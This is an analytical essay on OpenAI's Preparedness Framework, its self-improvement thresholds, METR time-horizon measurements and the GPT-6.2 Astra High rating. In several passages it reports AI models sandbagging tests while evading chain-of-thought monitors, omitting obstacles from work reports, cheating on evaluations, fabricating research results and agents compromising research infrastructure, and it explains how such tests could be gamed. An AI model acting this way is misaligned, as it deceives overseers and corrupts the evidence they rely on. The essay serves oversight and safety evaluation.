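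Goldman and Kahn reported the harshest comments. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that none of the company's safety promises were "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure drove its decisions.

They were reacting to one sentence in OpenAI's announcement. The next sentence gives OpenAI's conditions, including a public acknowledgement and safeguards stronger than the rival's. Goldman and Kahn don't mention these. They also write that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, which makes the clause sound like permission to match a competitor.

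OpenAI's conditions for relaxing its safeguards address part of the criticism. Suppose its safeguards stop 95% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival's stop 40%. The promise to remain more protective than the rival would alone let OpenAI drop to 41%. The other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, would prevent this unless the rival's model was so capable and easy to get that OpenAI's refusals no longer mattered. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk would increase, at a time when relaxing its safeguards would help it compete.

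Mowshowitz also warns that a company could cite a reckless rival whose model is well behind its own, even though a weaker model with no safeguards may add little danger. Two companies could also each claim that the other was the reckless one. He suggests requiring OpenAI to show a trusted third party that its model is no more capable than the rival's and that it takes every precaution the rival takes, and more. Stein-Perlman doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but he prefers a public promise to none.

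Marcus is right that the marginal-risk clause made OpenAI's commitments less firm, since the 2023 version had no such exception. But the two reviewers who studied the text most closely objected much less to this clause than to the vague safeguards. The vagueness seems more important, because OpenAI has to announce an adjustment under the clause but can interpret "sufficiently" generously without telling anyone.

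### An analysis of what the text demands

The most sweeping charge comes from Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance theory, which began in psychology as a way to study what an object lets people do. For example, a door with a flat metal plate encourages people to push it, and a locked door stops them from going through.

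The method labels each provision of a policy by how strongly it pushes someone towards or away from an action: "demand", "request", "encourage", "allow", "discourage" or "refuse". The paper treats "demand" and "refuse" as the strongest because nobody can work around them. It applies these labels to three actors: OpenAI's leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It also compares the framework with a list of 24 kinds of AI risk that MIT researchers compiled from the literature.

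Coggins and colleagues find that the framework requests some evaluation for three of the 24 kinds of risk, requests some research for three more, and merely allows OpenAI to evaluate the other 18. Self-improvement appears in two of the three kinds for which the framework requests systematic evaluation, dangerous capabilities and governance failure, the latter because faster AI research could outpace oversight. For a model "going 'rogue'", the framework requests only research. Coggins and colleagues class evaluation as a request rather than a demand even for self-improvement.

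The paper's most useful findings are about leadership. It points to the chief executive's control of the resources for testing, as well as his powers over the advisory group. It applies its strongest label, "refuses", only where OpenAI denies the group the power to block a decision, so the firmest wording it identifies protects the chief executive's freedom to overrule his safety advisers.

Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the board's committee in September 2024, so the paper overstates its case when it treats the committee as compromised because he helps to lead it. Its source, OpenAI's announcement of the committee earlier that year, was out of date. The board could still fail to restrain him, as it did when it tried to remove him in 2023.

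A bigger problem with the method is that part of its argument would apply to any voluntary policy, however strict. Coggins and colleagues say one reason the framework can't demand anything is that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". If OpenAI had promised to delete every Critical model within an hour, that promise would also be in a PDF. By the same logic, the framework couldn't refuse anything either, yet the paper says it does. Whether a rule is binding depends on whether someone will enforce it, which readers can't tell from the verbs in the document.

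Some of the labels are also debatable. OpenAI says its leadership "is responsible for Resourcing the implementation" of the framework. The paper reads this as letting the chief executive decide alone how much to spend, but it could equally mean that leadership must spend enough. The paper says the framework encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities because OpenAI deleted that rating, but OpenAI could already release such models under the 2023 rules. The tables also leave out the instruction to halt development at Critical, some of the strongest wording in the document.

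The count of 24 risks is weaker evidence than it seems, because it includes unfair discrimination and environmental harm. OpenAI never meant the Preparedness Framework to cover every harm from AI, and it tests separately for some of the harms the framework leaves out.

The authors acknowledge that they analysed only the April 2025 text and did not study how it interacts with regulation. Their results therefore can't show that the rewrite weakened anything. Applying the same method to the 2023 framework would probably also show that it required nothing, since that version was a PDF too and let the chief executive overrule the advisory group.

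### How firm the 2023 promises were

Critics had already made several of the complaints about the 2025 framework when the first version came out. Mowshowitz called that version very vague in several places and said it depended on OpenAI honouring its spirit. *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a review of the same version, recommended that OpenAI specify its safeguards for high-risk models and give safety staff a veto. Another early reaction, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, called for a stronger commitment to outside testing.

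The charge that leadership can do what it likes therefore applies to both versions. Mowshowitz wanted the Preparedness team, the advisory group, leadership and the board each to have a veto over releases and training runs, but neither version gives all four that power. Stein-Perlman expected that the advisory group and the board would not object to leadership's decisions, or would fail if they did, but this is a judgement about the people, not about a change in the text.

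The rules in the 2023 beta were also arguably unproven. The beta's tests were only illustrative, and no model had come close enough to Critical autonomy to show whether OpenAI would keep its promises.

Even so, a broken promise can be useful to outsiders. OpenAI had committed to independent audits, so Stein-Perlman could accuse it of ignoring that commitment. If OpenAI now releases a model without an outside evaluation, it can say that it didn't think one was needed.

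## The case that the halting threshold comes too late and cannot be checked

In December 2023, Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI could keep every promise in its 2023 framework and still stop too late. He thought it should stop well before a model could do any of the three things that counted as Critical for autonomy, and he would have halted development at High. A High model could already take a significant step towards improving itself, and he suspected that little time or ability separated the two levels.

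He also objected that a company following the rule stops only after it has made a Critical model, which he considered dangerous to have at all. He wanted OpenAI to count its mitigations only if they worked continuously, because a model able to escape might do so during training. He wanted the company to stop whenever further work might plausibly take the model to Critical without mitigations. If a model became Critical by accident, he thought OpenAI should isolate it and consider a rule requiring staff to delete it and alert the authorities.

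Part of this objection was unfair to the 2023 text, under which a forecast could stop a training run. It better fits the 2025 framework, whose table calls for a halt only once a model reaches Critical. *Scaling AI Safely*, the Federation of American Scientists' 2024 assessment of OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, similarly found both useful on balance but not conservative enough.

### How much progress fits into the wait

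A May 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, applied the objection to self-improvement. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that both indicators of Critical are met too late. The leading indicator, a superhuman research scientist, is met only once a model already does AI research better than the best people. Under the lagging indicator, progress accumulates while OpenAI waits to see whether the fivefold pace will last.

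The author takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that about three years of progress would accumulate in that time. But six months at five times the 2024 pace yields 30 months of progress, and three full years would take just over seven months.

| Pace compared with 2024 | Time at that pace | Progress, in months at the 2024 pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 months | 15 |
| 5 times | 6 months | 30 |
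| 5 times | 7 months | 35 |
| 5 times, then 10 times | 3 months of each | 45 |
| 4 times | 24 months | 96, without meeting the indicator |

The 30-month figure assumes that the pace jumps from normal to fivefold overnight and stays there, that the leading indicator hasn't been triggered first, and that OpenAI recognises the acceleration at once. The author rightly calls the overnight jump charitable to OpenAI. If the pace instead climbed steadily from normal to fivefold over a year, it would average three times the 2024 pace, and OpenAI would make another 36 months of progress before the six-month wait began. The author also expects the pace to keep rising to ten or twenty times normal. But six of the 30 months of progress would have happened anyway at the old pace, so the acceleration itself adds 24.

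The last row of the table is arguably the most worrying. The lagging indicator depends on the speed of progress and doesn't limit the total, so a company could make eight years of progress in two years, at four times the 2024 pace, without ever meeting it. A lower threshold would reduce how much progress a company could make before meeting it, and the post points out that Anthropic used a twofold one. Six months at that pace would yield only 12 months of progress.

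### Could anyone tell that the pace had reached five times?

The post also argues that OpenAI couldn't measure such an acceleration, even if it defined its terms. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, has estimated how long the efficiency of pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) takes to double. The post gives the estimate's 95% confidence interval as 4.5 to 14.3 months, a factor of about three. Recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely. The author concludes that a fivefold acceleration might already be "inside our measurement uncertainty".

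That is a slight overstatement. If OpenAI had one estimate for 2024 and another for the present, with independent errors as large as Epoch's, a measured fivefold speed-up would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 2.2-fold to 11-fold. OpenAI could then be fairly sure that research had accelerated, but not that it had passed the threshold. With only a few months of data, the range would probably be wider.

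METR made a measurement of this kind at Anthropic later in 2026, during an 11-week investigation of the company's research, and published its report on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval rules out a fivefold acceleration on that index, but it includes two, so the measurement couldn't show whether the company was above or below a twofold threshold. The post is therefore wrong if it means that nobody can measure such a pace, but right that a measurement close to the threshold might be inconclusive.

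The choice of measure matters even more. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. Anthropic was therefore far above a fivefold speed-up by its employees' impressions but far below it by benchmark scores. OpenAI's definition refers to generations of models, and neither measure counts these directly. OpenAI could fix part of this by defining a generation as a gain of a set number of points on a published index.

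### The case for an outside judge

OpenAI decides for itself whether it has reached the halting threshold. According to the post, self-improvement was the only Tracked Category without an outside evaluator in the GPT-5.5 safety report. For biology, OpenAI had SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. For cybersecurity, it had the Center again, the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular. Apollo Research even tested the model for sandbagging, which is only a Research Category.

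The pattern seems to have continued with GPT-6.2. In his review of the safety report, Mowshowitz names outside evaluators for biology and cybersecurity but none for self-improvement. Outsiders can do such evaluations if OpenAI lets them. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* summarizes an independent evaluation in which METR looked at whether GPT-5 could speed up AI research more than tenfold and concluded that it didn't pose a catastrophic risk in that way.

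In addition to outside tests, the post calls for independent bodies to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, because OpenAI has a huge commercial interest in continuing. The argument is strong when the threshold is as vague as Critical self-improvement, because the people who decide work for a company that would lose money if they said yes.

Outside evaluators don't by themselves solve this problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that in cybersecurity, where OpenAI did have outside evaluators, the UK institute was unable to properly test the final safeguards on GPT-5.5. OpenAI said its own testers had confirmed that those safeguards blocked all the serious jailbreaks they had verified, but the public had only the company's word for it.

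An outside judge would also need access to models that the public never sees, and METR's work at Anthropic shows that a company can grant it. But Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Trusting METR on those points is better than having to trust the company, but readers still can't check the findings themselves.

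The speed of progress also makes the threshold hard to check. At five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would make 55 weeks' worth of progress during an 11-week investigation. An outside judge could keep up only with continuous access, and OpenAI would have to agree in advance to act on the judge's finding.

### A halt at a two-month time horizon

The post proposes that OpenAI replace its halting threshold and instead halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, as evaluated by an independent body. The 50% time horizon is the length of task that an AI agent is predicted to complete half the time, where length is how long METR estimates the task takes human experts. METR makes the prediction by fitting a curve to the agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths, mostly in software.

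The author chose two months because a good researcher needs roughly that long, without AI, to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The author admits the figure is somewhat arbitrary and perhaps still too permissive, but thinks a concrete promise matters more than the exact number. The horizon was doubling about every three and a half months, which would leave "roughly, hopefully, two years to prepare".

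METR couldn't have applied this rule when the post came out. On 8 May 2026, it added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In March, METR (2026) had described a set of about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, more than twenty times the 16-hour limit.

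The unit also needs a definition. If two months means working time, about 350 hours, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to that length in about 16 months at the post's doubling rate. If it means every hour on the calendar, about 1,460, reaching it would take about 23 months. The post's estimate of two years fits the calendar count better, although that count includes hours when people writing a paper would not be working.

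METR has since extended its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include more open-ended work and some tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 16-hour limit therefore applies to the older set of tasks. However, the supply of long tasks that suit METR's tests is still limited. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most work taking people more than 16 hours isn't self-contained, and that many of the more scalable measures wouldn't use human hours at all. A company that had promised to halt at two months might then find that nobody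 still produces the measurement its promise depends on.

#### How much the noise matters

Near the old limit, the errors were very large. Understanding AI, a newsletter, reports that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, ran from 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every three and a half months, it would take about 13 months to grow from the lower figure to the higher one. David Rein of METR wrote that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it".

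With enough long tasks, the problem might be more manageable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the post's rate, a halt would then come about four months early or late, which is tolerable compared with the six months or more that OpenAI's lagging indicator might require. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. That favours another idea in the post, that OpenAI could define its fivefold acceleration by how quickly the horizon doubles. But a rule based only on speed would again put no limit on the total.

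#### Whether the horizon measures the right ability

A model with a two-month horizon on software tasks might not be able to do two months of research. METR's tasks have clear instructions, and most have answers that can be checked automatically, while a researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates how long a real research task an AI can complete. If so, the proposed halt could come well before a model could automate research.

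A two-month threshold could also come too late. *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, a critique of the measure, mentions METR's own suggestion that substantially automating AI research may require a horizon of only tens of hours. After that point, the horizon would still have to double several times to reach two months. These objections conflict because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated research. The proposal makes the threshold easier to check, but it doesn't show that the threshold is in the right place.

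A halt would also give companies a reason to want a low score on the test. *How to game the METR plot* notes that in 2025 only 14 of METR's tasks were between one and four hours long, and that their topics were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar ones. To lower its score, a company could leave such tasks out of training or give METR a poorly configured version of the model. The model might also do badly on purpose. An independent judge would need to control how the test was run and to test unreleased models as well. METR's chart covers only public models, and in May 2026 it had no figure for GPT-5.5.

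### Replies in favour of a later line

OpenAI could answer that three years need not pass before a model counts as Critical, since either indicator is enough. If a model became a superhuman research scientist before research sped up, it would be Critical immediately. This is a fair reply, but it depends on OpenAI recognising such a model without a named test.

Another reply is that an early halt would give up AI's help with safety research. Suppose OpenAI's staff need 24 months to find a reliable way to detect sabotage by a research model, and a somewhat stronger assistant would let them do it in 8. Halting just before they had that assistant would delay them by 16 months, while less careful rivals carried on. How much this matters depends on whether staff can trust the assistant's work, and on how much they could do with the models they already have. The possible delay is a reason not to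 halt too soon, but it doesn't show that five times the 2024 pace is the right threshold.

The two-month proposal was already a compromise on timing. In the post's comments, one reader wanted companies to stop immediately, arguing that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a later pause harder. The response was that this would be ideal, but that a future threshold would be more politically acceptable.

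The best answer is probably that OpenAI meant the High threshold as the early warning, and GPT-6.2 Astra did reach High in November 2026, before OpenAI had rated any model Critical in this category. But if Mowshowitz was right that the gap between the levels is short, OpenAI may have little time to act on the warning. The framework also sets no deadlines for the work to be done between High and Critical. OpenAI could meet much of the objection without moving the Critical threshold if it promised to publish its Critical safeguards, and have outsiders test them, before training a model stronger than the one that had reached High.

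## Can the thresholds be measured? The first High rating for self-improvement

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, rating Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) points out that the two models have the same ratings in the other Tracked Categories.

OpenAI defines High as an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a good mid-career engineer, which no benchmark can measure directly. But OpenAI also published two reports in the autumn of 2026 on how much work its agents were doing, and outsiders can compare the rating with those.

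OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it has deployed "externally", so it must have considered GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September, below High. Its flagship therefore went from below the threshold to above it in less than eleven weeks.

The word "externally" also leaves open whether a model reached High inside the company earlier. The obvious candidate is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. If that model was nearly as good at research as its successor, OpenAI's staff may have had a High model before the public heard of one. OpenAI promises to publish test results only for major deployments, so the promise may never apply to a model it holds back.

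### What the five tests ask of a model

OpenAI based the rating on five tests, which Mowshowitz lists in his review of the system card.

| Test | Stage | The model's task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Initial | Work out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Initial | Write a small program for an OpenAI chip that does a calculation faster than a reference version and gets the same output |
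| NanoGPT | Secondary | Reduce the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Secondary | Make an already trained model better at one task through further training, with limited time and computing power |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Secondary | Build a model from the data of a machine-learning competition, for ranking against reference solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to a research engineer's daily work. The kernel test matters because a faster kernel lets OpenAI run more experiments on the same chips.

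NanoGPT is the most interesting of the five for comparing the two versions of the framework. An AI system that halved the training time in this test, on the same chips and without help, would arguably meet OpenAI's 2023 example of Critical research ability, which was a validated doubling in compute efficiency. In 2026, the same result would count as evidence for High. The 2026 treatment makes more sense for a gain on such a small model, but the difference shows how far the threshold has moved.

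Only one of the four tests OpenAI listed for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 remains, the machine-learning competitions, and it has been revised. Replacing tests is normal, because a test stops being informative once every new model does well on it. But the High threshold is a comparison with 2024, and each replacement makes it harder to trace progress since then.

Like the older tests, these five don't measure how much faster a researcher works with the model's help. Mowshowitz thinks the tests don't give a great picture by themselves but are good enough when combined with a general impression from internal use. A sensible panel would probably decide this way, but the rating then depends partly on impressions, and METR's study of Anthropic found that employees' impressions of their own speed-up far exceeded the change in benchmark scores.

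#### A jump in one test, and drops in others

Mowshowitz calls Astra's gain on NanoGPT "a huge jump". He takes it as a sign that AI, once good enough, quickly goes from being little help with a task to being very helpful.

This is a problem for a threshold that is supposed to give early warning. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a test right to pass. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time passes about 3% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time passes about 60%. The tester may see almost no passes until a model can already do the job. If research ability as a whole behaves like this, OpenAI's models could go from "below High" to well above it in a single release. A test that gave credit for each step would show the improvement sooner.

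Some scores also fell, and Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to be more curious about why. A drop could be due to chance or to the model's confusion about the format for using tools, which OpenAI suspected when o3-mini scored zero at reproducing employees' code. The model could also be deliberately underperforming.

OpenAI has reasons to take that last possibility seriously. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on tests without getting caught. The monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors.

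Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra held back on OpenAI's biology tests, which showed little progress while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He doesn't make the same claim about self-improvement. Most of OpenAI's evidence about evading monitors comes from cases in which it told the model to evade them, which is weak evidence of what a model does unprompted.

The problem hardly matters for Astra's High rating, because a model that held back would be even more capable than its scores show. It matters more for the findings that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were below High.

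### Should Sol be below High?

Sol is a cheaper model for everyday work, and it scores very close to Astra on some measures. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Sol came within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about one fifth of the cost. Mowshowitz also found very little difference between the two on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, but other tests showed substantial differences.

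OpenAI's separate ratings make sense if research requires skills that general benchmarks don't measure. For example, a model could write code as well as Astra and still be worse at working out why an experiment failed.

But the definition of High concerns the help researchers get, and cost affects that. Suppose a researcher's budget pays for either one Astra agent or five Sol agents. If the work is twenty small, separate coding jobs, the five Sol agents may well finish sooner. If it is one hard problem that Sol can't solve, five copies of Sol probably won't solve it either. So which model helps OpenAI's researchers more depends on the kind of work they do. OpenAI says many of its employees already use Sol as their default model, for both technical and other work.

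The rating may still be right, but OpenAI seems to apply the threshold as a measure of a model's skill at research tasks, which it can test, even though it wrote the threshold as a measure of how much a whole organisation gains.

### What OpenAI's agents were doing in 2026

OpenAI published its first research acceleration report on 6 September, saying it wanted to help the public understand how AI is driving research inside the leading developers. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay at the same time. According to Fortune (2026), he called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

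OpenAI's headline figure was that its agents worked 3.1 days for each day its researchers worked. Fortune described this as more than three days of "research output", which overstates it. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI counted how long its agents ran and hadn't shown that 3.1 times the running time produces 3.1 times the science. An agent that spends eight hours on a bug an engineer would have fixed in one hour adds eight hours to the total.

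OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August and rose along with the use of Codex, the company's programming tool. eWeek points out that the available computing power had also grown substantially. If each researcher ran 30% more experiments with 30% more computing power, the agents might have caused all of the increase or none of it. The average also counts only active experimenters, so it would rise if people who used to run one experiment a month stopped running any, even if nobody else ran more.

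Other findings are easier to interpret. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents had taken over some of the troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do, but rarely did any high-level planning. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes had required human intervention at least once.

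#### Success without help

OpenAI estimated in November that the agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours had doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it had reached 35%, higher than the March rate on the shorter tasks.

That is fast progress. But OpenAI made these estimates itself, about its own work, and several things besides better agents could have moved them.

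Apart from the agents' ability, the most obvious influence on their average success rate is the mix of tasks. OpenAI put the success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and at 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the agents' work were split evenly between the two, they would succeed 52% of the time. If researchers then handed over more monitoring, so that it made up 80% of the work, the average would rise to 68% with no change in the agents. Researchers may also give an agent harder jobs as they come to trust it, and its success rate would then understate how much it had improved.

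A success rate is also reliable only if each task is checked accurately, and the GPT-6.2 models make checking harder. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that both were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Suppose an agent runs out of storage, tests a new training method on a tenth of the data, and reports that the method works without mentioning the cut. A busy researcher might count that as a success and discover the mistake a month later.

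The unaided rate could also understate how useful the agents are, because it leaves out work they finish with help, and human engineers ask questions too. If the agents attempt 100 tasks, finish 30 alone and finish another 35 after someone steps in, the unaided rate is 30%, but the researchers have 65 finished tasks.

None of these figures shows how much faster OpenAI's research went than it would have gone without the agents.

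### Did the rating come too late?

The success rates suggest that the rating was, if anything, early. A mid-career engineer who could finish only a third of half-day jobs without help, or who succeeded at only a quarter of a certain kind of coding work, would not be highly performant. But the October rates may describe agents running on older models than GPT-6.2 Astra, and a newer model could do considerably better.

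The amount of work agents do supports the opposite conclusion. If a researcher has 3.1 days of agent time for each day they work, the agents need to be only about a third as productive per day as a good engineer to match one. As a rough illustration, if 35% of agent days each produced a full day of useful engineering and the rest produced nothing, 3.1 agent days would produce about 1.1 useful days, which would put OpenAI almost exactly at the High threshold.

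This calculation is crude. It combines a running time from September with a success rate from October, counts an hour of an agent's running time as an hour of a person's work, and leaves out the time researchers spend finding and fixing failures. If checking the failures took a researcher two hours a day, much of the gain would disappear. Still, the calculation suggests that OpenAI was near High in the early autumn.

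The baseline also makes a late rating more likely than an early one. OpenAI compares its researchers with those of 2024, so help from every model since then counts towards High, but it rates each model separately. If GPT-6 Astra took OpenAI's researchers 95% of the way to the threshold, and better tools and practice with the model took them the remaining 5% in October, they would have reached High without any new model to rate.

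The rating therefore seems to have come roughly on time, perhaps some weeks late. That is about as small an error as anyone could expect with a definition like this one. What happened inside the company is less certain, because of GPT-6.1 Astra.

A delay of a few weeks would also have changed little in practice. The High row for self-improvement lists only security controls, and GPT-6 Astra already had strict ones because of its Critical rating in cybersecurity. OpenAI encrypted the model's checkpoints, restricted access to them, and monitored all use of the model with tools. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and then restricted that use for an initial period.

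Mowshowitz wasn't surprised by the rating and didn't call it late. He gave OpenAI credit for admitting that Astra was High "rather than dodging". The definition is loose enough that a company could quite easily have avoided the rating.

### The dangers OpenAI sees in a High model

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI didn't name any harm that a model at the High level for self-improvement might cause. It does so in the GPT-6.2 system card, and naming the harm may prove more useful than the rating.

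A model doing research could corrupt work that later decisions depend on, for example by altering test results. OpenAI also lists unsuitable training data as a way this could happen. A model preparing data for its successor could leave out examples of an AI system admitting a mistake. Each file would look fine to a reviewer, but the successor might be worse at admitting mistakes.

The other danger is that research agents may act without permission. OpenAI says they may get opportunities to obtain credentials or model weights. Something similar had already happened. Help Net Security reports that on 20 July 2026 OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

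The framework's text leaves open whether a High rating in self-improvement requires anything beyond protection against theft. This threat model suggests that it does, because protection against theft would hardly be enough to stop a model from sabotaging OpenAI's research. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened the containment of its internal training and testing.

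But the self-improvement rating may not have been the reason for these safeguards. OpenAI says it applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to both models, including Sol, which is below High for self-improvement. Both are Critical in cybersecurity, which would call for such measures anyway. A model rated High only in self-improvement would show what OpenAI thinks that rating requires, but OpenAI is unlikely ever to build one.

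OpenAI strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. This measure is particularly relevant to self-improvement. Even if security controls kept a rival from stealing Astra's weights, the rival could still send Astra a million research problems and train its own model on the replies.

#### Containing an agent and trusting its work

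The safeguards are better suited to the danger of agents acting without permission. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It runs them in sandboxes inside virtual machines, which separate the work from the underlying computer, and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models attack this system by trying to get online, break out, or contact agents they should be isolated from. If they succeed, OpenAI learns of the weakness before a model in training finds it.

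None of this does much to prevent corrupted research, because a model can alter a test result from inside the sandbox, using files it is allowed to access. OpenAI has to rely on the model's alignment, monitoring and people checking the work.

Some evidence on alignment is encouraging. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra was flagged for more serious misalignment about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But if agents do twice as much work, halving the rate of incidents leaves their total number unchanged.

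Mowshowitz is more pessimistic about the same results. He expects that tests will become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and that keeping models aligned will get harder. He therefore reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind. He accepts that monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape "for now". He calls OpenAI's steps "not nothing", but doesn't expect them to be enough when it matters most.

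His pessimism seems justified about monitoring in particular, because OpenAI itself found that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was harder still in some tests.

### How far Astra is from Critical

A model is Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it causes a generation of progress in one-fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

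Judging by OpenAI's reports, its agents are not superhuman research scientists. They rarely plan research at a high level, and in October they still failed most half-day tasks when nobody helped. They may be much better than people at some narrow jobs, such as speeding up a kernel overnight, but a large part of a scientist's work is choosing which experiment to run next.

OpenAI has less evidence to draw on for self-improvement than for the other categories. The GPT-6.2 system card has separate sections on tests for the Critical level in biology and in cybersecurity, but its section on self-improvement tests covers only the High level. For biology, OpenAI has also begun to prepare for a Critical model by working out four scenarios in detail.

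Release dates give a rough check on the pace of progress. OpenAI gave trusted partners access to GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which is two steps in just under 21 weeks. The step from o1 to o3, OpenAI's example of a generation, took 20 weeks by the framework's arithmetic. If each step in 2026 was as large as that one, OpenAI was moving at about twice the 2024 pace, well short of five times.

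OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and 9 points higher on a test of scientific work, both at less than a third of the cost. The higher scores look like an ordinary update. The fall in cost is more impressive, because a research agent that costs a third as much can run three times as often on the same budget. On the broad index, Mowshowitz had too few data points to tell whether the new model was on or above the existing trend.

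The pace would be closer to the threshold if GPT-6.1 Astra counted as its own step. OpenAI would then have made three steps in those 21 weeks, or one every seven weeks, almost three times the 2024 pace. OpenAI also paused some training during this period, and it says its new safety requirements slow its releases. If the pauses delayed work by a month, the three steps took about 16 weeks of work, nearly four times the 2024 pace. The framework counts calendar time, so OpenAI wouldn't have to subtract the pauses, and it's hard to justify treating GPT-6.1 as a full generation. But OpenAI's pace over the same five months can come out at twice the 2024 rate or almost four times, depending on choices that the framework leaves to OpenAI.

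#### METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest outside judgement on the Critical threshold in 2026 came from METR, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and had access to its chain of thought. METR concluded that the model did not make fully automated AI research possible and was below Critical for self-improvement, according to Buntz (2026) in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*.

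METR reached this conclusion without an estimate of the model's time horizon that it considered robust, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested. The 50% time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

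The cheating also affects how useful such a model is. Buntz quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-5.6 sometimes fabricated research results. A researcher who has to check every number may be better off with a slower assistant who doesn't make them up.

Even the lowest of METR's figures is well above what OpenAI's agents achieved on real work later in the year. Those agents succeeded unaided on 46% of tasks of two to four hours, so they probably had a 50% chance of success on tasks of around two or three hours. METR's tasks are tidier than research inside a company, where an agent may need to know why a colleague chose an unusual setting months earlier. The gap is a good reason not to treat an 11-hour time horizon as 11 hours of research.

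METR could rule out Critical without a reliable estimate because it judged that the model was not significantly ahead of others in software and research work. A rough judgement is enough while a model is far below the threshold. For a model close to it, an estimate ranging from 13 to 11,400 hours would not show whether the model had crossed it. GPT-6.2 Astra is closer to the threshold than GPT-5.6 Sol was, but the outside evaluators Mowshowitz names in his review of Astra tested biology and cybersecurity.

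## Would OpenAI halt? The first Critical rating, in cybersecurity

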